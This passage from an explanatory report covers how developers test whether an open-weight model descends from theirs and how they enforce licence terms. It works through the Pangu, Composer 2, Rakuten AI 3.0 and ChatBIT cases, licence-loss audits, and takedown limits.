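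Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had made the model by further training another company's model. It said that some of the code drew on open-source projects and that it had followed their licences. A developer can use another project's code under licence and still train new weights from scratch.

The method has several weaknesses. It reduces billions of weights to fewer than 200 numbers for a model with 48 layers, and discards the detailed arrangement of the weights that makes random starting points so distinctive. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so the curves are fairly smooth, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly without any common origin. Treating every layer as separate evidence therefore exaggerates the significance of the match.

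Similar designs and training methods could also produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they regarded as natural variation even among models that share training methods. The average of 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen is only slightly above that range. A comparison of 12 models is too small to show how often independent models would correlate this strongly.

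The match was unusual enough to justify an investigation, but it didn't prove that Huawei had copied Qwen. Both models' weights were published, so other researchers can apply stronger tests, especially one that allows for a changed architecture. Huawei could also answer the claim by giving an independent expert its early checkpoints. The earliest checkpoints of a model trained from scratch produce nonsense because its weights start out random, whereas those of a model made from Qwen would work reasonably well.

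### Two million models and fifty descendants

Suppose Larkspur's developer scans a site with 2 million models, 50 of which descend from Larkspur. The developer's test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 unrelated models. It would flag about 48 descendants and about 200 unrelated models, so only about 19% of the flagged models would be descendants, despite the low false-alarm rate.

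The table shows how the result changes with the threshold. The first row uses the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, and the last assumes that the strictest threshold also misses more descendants.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Descendants flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flagged models that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87.8% | 44 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 48 | 200 | 19% |
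| 1 in 100 million | 95% | 48 | 0.02 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80% | 40 | 0.02 | Over 99.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 million, the developer has only about a 2% chance of flagging any unrelated model in the whole scan. Missing another eight descendants seems reasonable if it avoids 200 false accusations.

In the training-order test, a p-value threshold 10,000 times stricter can require only 2.3 times as many passages. If the correlation is 0.01, the tester needs about 140,000 passages for the expected result to reach a p-value of 1 in 10,000, and about 315,000 to reach 1 in 100 million.

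Other methods can't adopt the stricter threshold because their inventors haven't measured false-alarm rates that low. If a test gives no false alarms in n independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 such comparisons, and showing that it is below 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million.

Extremely small p-values also need some caution, because they are correct only if the test's assumptions hold and the tester ran it properly. The chance that somebody mislabelled a file or made a programming error is much higher than 1 in 100 million, as the mistake in Pythia's documentation illustrates.

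The numbers look very different when there is already a reason to suspect a particular model, such as the leaked model identifier in the Composer 2 case. Suppose other evidence gives a 10% chance that a service uses Larkspur. If it then fails the test with 87.8% detection and 1% false alarms, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.878) / (0.1 × 0.878 + 0.9 × 0.01),

or about 91%. The same result in a blind scan would leave the probability at 0.2%. Cheap tests of this kind are therefore useful for checking a specific suspicion or choosing which models to examine more carefully.

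A second test can remove most false alarms from a scan, but it should use a different kind of evidence. If two models give similar answers because they share training data, a second comparison of answers may produce the same false alarm, while a test of the weights probably won't.

### What to put in the report

A developer who accuses somebody should give outsiders enough information to repeat the test and challenge the result. The report should contain:

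- **The exact models:** hashes of both sets of weights and the date of each download. For an online service, it should include every prompt and answer, with the dates and settings.
- **The plan:** the method and threshold, with evidence that the developer chose them before seeing the result.
- **The search:** how many models and methods the developer tried. Somebody who runs 20 tests and reports only the best has roughly 20 times the stated chance of a false alarm.
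- **The comparisons:** scores for known descendants and for unrelated models, including some with a similar design and similar training data.
- **The false-alarm rate:** where the number comes from and which assumptions it requires.
- **Other explanations:** why the evidence doesn't point to distillation, a common ancestor or copying in the opposite direction.
- **An independent repeat:** the same test by somebody with no stake in the outcome, using published code.

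Even then, the result is evidence of a technical connection and doesn't establish whether anyone broke a licence. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only basis for enforcement, and Thakur and Khoury say the same test could be used to support unfounded claims as well as honest audits.

Larkspur's developer can make a strong report about Nightjar because it can download Nightjar's weights. Merging and quantization did not change the number or size of the layers, so the developer can convert the 4-bit values back to ordinary numbers and compare the models directly. It can use shuffled copies to calculate a p-value, so it doesn't need to find unrelated models with the same layout. The signing log shows that Larkspur existed before Nightjar appeared.

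Showing that Nightjar also contains Redwing, the university's fine-tuned version, takes another step, since Redwing is itself mostly Larkspur. The developer can subtract Larkspur's weights from both models and compare what remains. If the stranger mixed Larkspur with Redwing, then

Nightjar − Larkspur = λ(Redwing − Larkspur) + rounding error,

where λ is Redwing's share of the mixture. Suppose the rounding error from quantization is ten times as large as the change that came from Redwing. The cosine similarity between the two differences would be only about 0.1. But for two unrelated lists of 30 billion numbers, it would typically be around 0.000006, so even this faint match would be very hard to explain by chance.

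## Finding a breach and acting on it

A lineage test can show that Nightjar contains Larkspur's weights. Before acting on the result, Larkspur's developer also has to know which terms applied to the stranger and which ones the stranger broke. This can be hard because licence terms often get lost as people pass models and datasets along.

### How often licence terms disappear

A research group at Queen's University in Canada has measured the problem in three audits. The most recent, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub that loads the model. The researchers sorted licences into categories by what they require, then checked whether the dataset's category still appeared on the application.

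Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stricter obligations survived in less than 7%. For example, 15,678 chains began with a share-alike dataset, but only 739 ended with a share-alike application. When a stricter licence disappeared, a permissive one usually replaced it.

Licences written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama licences, carried over in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 declared one from a different category. Copyleft software licences carried over in 39.0% of the steps from model to application. Programmers have had tools for checking copyleft terms for decades, but Jewitt and colleagues know of no tool that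 tracks a licence from Hugging Face to GitHub.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. This figure may be too high because the researchers counted the label "other" as undeclared, and some publishers use it for custom licences. One popular text-analysis model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label and appears in 1,656 applications. Of the 21 training datasets it lists, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

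*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), the group's earlier audit, covered 1.6 million models and about 136,000 GitHub projects. It concluded that 35.5% of the links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. But the result depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. When the researchers applied two existing sets of rules to the same data, they found violations in only 3.2% and 1.1% of links.

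Most of the difference comes from applications that have a permissive licence but use a model with a machine-learning licence. These account for 84.9% of the violations, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older rules leave out the duties in newer licences. The criticism is reasonable, but their figure probably overstates the problem. An application often just downloads the model from Hugging Face, so its author hasn't redistributed the weights, and users still get them from the original page with the original licence. An MIT label on the author's own code may then be correct.

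The third audit, in which Jewitt and colleagues found that few permissively labelled models include their licence text, also compared the two platforms. On GitHub, 74.2% of the applications had both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face. Large organisations did no better, with only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 leading publishers having both. The researchers suggest that the platforms encourage different habits, since GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, while Hugging Face uploaders usually just pick a label for the model's page. A developer that omits its own licence text is in a poor position to complain when others fail to pass it on.

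All three audits over-represent popular models, and the two from 2026 can follow only models whose training data is declared. The audits also measure labels and documents, not how people use the models. A company that uses Larkspur to check its own software and drops the licence label may have broken the flow-down clause without attacking anyone, while a criminal could keep every notice in place.

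### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own coding model. Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn had identified the model it was built on, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a server on their own computer, which made the requests readable. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a type of further training. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2.

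Yulun Du, a researcher at Moonshot AI, then tested Composer 2 and found that its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, matched K2.5's exactly. Du posted that Composer 2 was almost certainly Moonshot's model with extra training, and accused Cursor of ignoring the licence and paying nothing. The post has since disappeared, but the Russian site vc.ru preserved it.

A matching tokenizer is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can combine a published tokenizer with newly trained weights. The internal name made the case much stronger, and Cursor's admission settled it. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the open-source base and said it accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute, according to Financial Express. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi at launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*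 (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but other accounts say Fynn's post came first.

Moonshot then contradicted Du's accusation from its official account. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership".

It is therefore unclear whether Cursor broke any terms. K2.5's public licence requires the model's name to be displayed above a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue. Financial Express put Cursor's revenue at over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Under that licence alone, Cursor's failure to display the name would look like a breach. But the arrangement with Fireworks may have replaced that requirement, and the companies don't appear to have published the arrangement's terms.

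Cursor soon corrected the omission. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 as the base model and says the company chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, running speed and other criteria. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

The discovery also attracted political attention. In April, two committees of the US House of Representatives announced an investigation of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and the travel company Airbnb. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) concerns national security, not licensing. In November the committees reported that Anysphere planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026). Being open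 about a model's origins can evidently cause a company trouble even when it complies with the licence, which gives other companies a reason to stay quiet.

### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

The Japanese company Rakuten published Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. According to the Taiwanese site KOCPC, the model was built on DeepSeek V3, and Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file. Critics called this "license laundering". Rakuten then added a NOTICE file that acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright.

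Using Apache 2.0 for the new model was not necessarily a problem, since the MIT licence allows other terms for derivatives as long as the original notice and licence text stay with them. If KOCPC's account is right, removing the file broke that condition, and the NOTICE file repaired the breach only if it also included the licence text.

The answer also depends on which version of V3 Rakuten used. When DeepSeek (2024) first released V3, it included a separate licence file for the model. *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*, an entry in ScanCode LicenseDB, identifies this as a custom DeepSeek licence that is not permissive. DeepSeek later released revised versions of V3 under MIT. If Rakuten started from the first release, an Apache label would have left out DeepSeek's use restrictions as well as its name.

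Public criticism appears to have been the only penalty. Rakuten's Hugging Face page still listed the model at the end of April 2026, and there is no sign that DeepSeek took legal action.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to make ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Reuters couldn't establish whether the army had put it into service. Some experts doubted how capable the tool could be, because the fine-tuning used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

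Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing heavily in its own AI. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced it would make Llama available to US defence and national security agencies, an exception to its ban on military use.

This is the clearest conflict with a use restriction of the three cases, and it had the least effect on the people responsible. Meta had no hosted account to close and no realistic way to make the researchers delete the weights. It learned about ChatBIT because the researchers had described their work in a public paper, and it would probably never have known if the army had built the tool in secret.

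### Before contacting anyone

Larkspur's developer should save the evidence before it complains, because the other side may change or delete it. For Nightjar, this means downloading every file, computing the hashes, and saving the model's page, licence and version history. For an online service, the developer should record its prompts, the answers and the network traffic, with dates. Anyone who wanted to confirm Fynn's finding after Cursor blocked inspection had to rely on records made earlier. An independent expert should make a separate copy, so that nobody can plausibly accuse the developer of inventing the evidence.

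The service's terms may forbid inspecting its traffic. A developer that breaks them to gather evidence could face a claim itself, so it should get legal advice first and use only its own account.

Once a test shows that the suspect model descends from Larkspur, the developer has to work out which terms apply. It should record each person or company that passed the model on, along with the version and licence each received. The Rakuten case shows why the version matters. It matters for ChatBIT too, since Meta released both the first Llama and Llama 2 in a 13-billion-weight size, under different terms.

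Private agreements can also determine whether a use is a breach. Du was right about where Composer 2 came from but, by Moonshot's later account, wrong that its use was unauthorised. Checking with Moonshot's sales team and hosting partners might have prevented a public accusation that the company had to correct within about a day.

The developer's record would trace Nightjar back to Redwing, whose licence omitted Larkspur's ban on cyberattacks. The developer should also contact the university that published Redwing, since the university's omission may explain why the stranger left out the ban too.

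### Giving notice

In a useful notice, the developer identifies the model by its hash, explains the evidence, names the term the recipient broke, and asks for a specific correction by a specific date. It could give Nightjar's publisher 14 days to name Larkspur as a parent and either resolve the conflict between the two licences or take the model down.

Many breaches are easy to fix. In the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that changing the application's licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they counted between models and applications. A new licence would not resolve the rest. For instance, a company that sells a product built on a non-commercial model has to get permission or replace the model.

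Companies with a reputation to protect have good reason to respond to a notice. Rakuten and Cursor both corrected the public record without a court order. The stranger behind Nightjar might ignore a notice, but after receiving it they could not later claim ignorance of Larkspur's terms.

### Asking a hub or host to remove a model

If the publisher doesn't respond, the developer can write to the site that hosts the model. US copyright law protects a website from liability for its users' uploads if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. The uploader can object. The site then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

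This procedure is weak for models because it covers only copyright infringement, and copyright may not protect weights. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages, so the developer should be open about the legal uncertainty. It can also point to anything else in the upload that it owns. If the stranger copied Larkspur's documentation or software, copyright protects those much more clearly. But the stranger could rewrite the documentation, remove the software and upload the weights again.

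A hub can also act under its own rules, whether or not the law requires it to. Those rules may cover misleading labels, stolen files or models built for attacks. In the EU, hosting services must give people a way to report illegal content and explain a removal to the uploader.

Removal isn't always the best request. If the only problem is a missing credit, the developer could ask the hub to correct the licence label and list Larkspur as the parent model, so that later users know where Nightjar came from. Removing the page might send them to a copy elsewhere with no documentation. Removal makes more sense when someone has modified Larkspur to help with attacks, because reducing the number of people who find that version is worth some loss of information.

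A company that runs a model for customers can do more about a breach than a site that stores files. If Moonshot had objected to Composer 2, it could have asked Fireworks to stop serving the model. That could have interrupted Cursor's product immediately, although Cursor could still have downloaded K2.5 and arranged its own hosting.

### Ending the licence and suing

A company has a practical reason to take the termination of its licence seriously if it needs updates, support or early access to the next version, or if its own customers ask for proof that its models are properly licensed. Termination may mean little to the stranger, who may never have accepted the licence. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to use gated access or contracts rather than rely on labels.

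Courts have enforced open source licences on ordinary software, where the copyright claim is strong. Jewitt and colleagues cite a French appeal court that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange in 2024 for violating the GPL, a share-alike licence. Their later audit cites a Milan court's ruling that a company had lost its permission under another open source licence by ignoring the conditions, and was therefore infringing copyright. Both cases concerned code written by people, so neither shows that a developer could win the same claim over weights.

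The table shows what each step can achieve against different opponents.

| Step | Company with a product | Anonymous uploader | Foreign state body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often gets a correction, especially if it is cheap | May get no reply | May get a denial, or nothing |
| Request to a hub or host | Can interrupt a hosted product, but not one on the company's own servers | Can remove the page, though the uploader can open another account | Has no effect on private machines |
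| Termination | Threatens future access and the company's reputation | Has little practical effect | Has almost no practical effect |
| Lawsuit | Can lead to a settlement, damages or a court order | Requires finding the person first | Faces legal immunity and a judgment that is very hard to enforce |

A court can order a hub to reveal what it knows about an uploader, but that may be only an email address and a foreign IP address. Suing a foreign government is harder still because US law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits. There are exceptions, including for some commercial activity, but a military laboratory is unlikely to fit one. The developer's most useful option may be to give its evidence to its own government, which has diplomatic and intelligence tools that a company lacks.

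### Copies that a takedown cannot reach

Deleting a model from a hub removes only the hub's copy. The hub can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

Suppose people downloaded Nightjar 5,000 times before the hub removed it, and 12 of them uploaded it again. Eight uploaded the same files, so the hub could find those copies by comparing hashes. The other four quantized the model again or merged it with something else, which changed the hashes. The developer would have to find those four copies with a lineage test and report them separately. Even if the hub removed all 12, up to 5,000 private copies could remain.

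Datasets have the same problem. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT label although the copyright owners had never given permission. The Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023, but developers had already trained models on it, as Jewitt and colleagues describe. The withdrawal didn't change those models or end the legal risk for companies that had used pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had acquired from pirate sources, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026.

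A takedown can still be useful, because many people look for models only on large hubs. It is most useful in the first hours, before copies spread. Taking down Nightjar would do little to reduce the danger, though, because anyone who wants Larkspur's hacking skills can download Larkspur itself. It would mainly enforce the licence. A takedown would do more to reduce the danger if the stranger had added new attack skills or removed Larkspur's refusals.

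Private use is harder to deal with because the developer usually doesn't know about it. Someone who runs Larkspur on a computer without an internet connection sends no requests that anyone else could log. The three audits couldn't detect such use either, because they examined only public pages and code.

Composer 2, Rakuten AI 3.0 and ChatBIT all came to light because somebody released a product, a model or a paper. Without a public release, the developer has to hope for a leak, a report from an employee, or documents from a lawsuit. If a criminal uses Nightjar to attack a hospital, investigators might find the weights on a seized computer and the developer could help them identify the model, but only after the attack.
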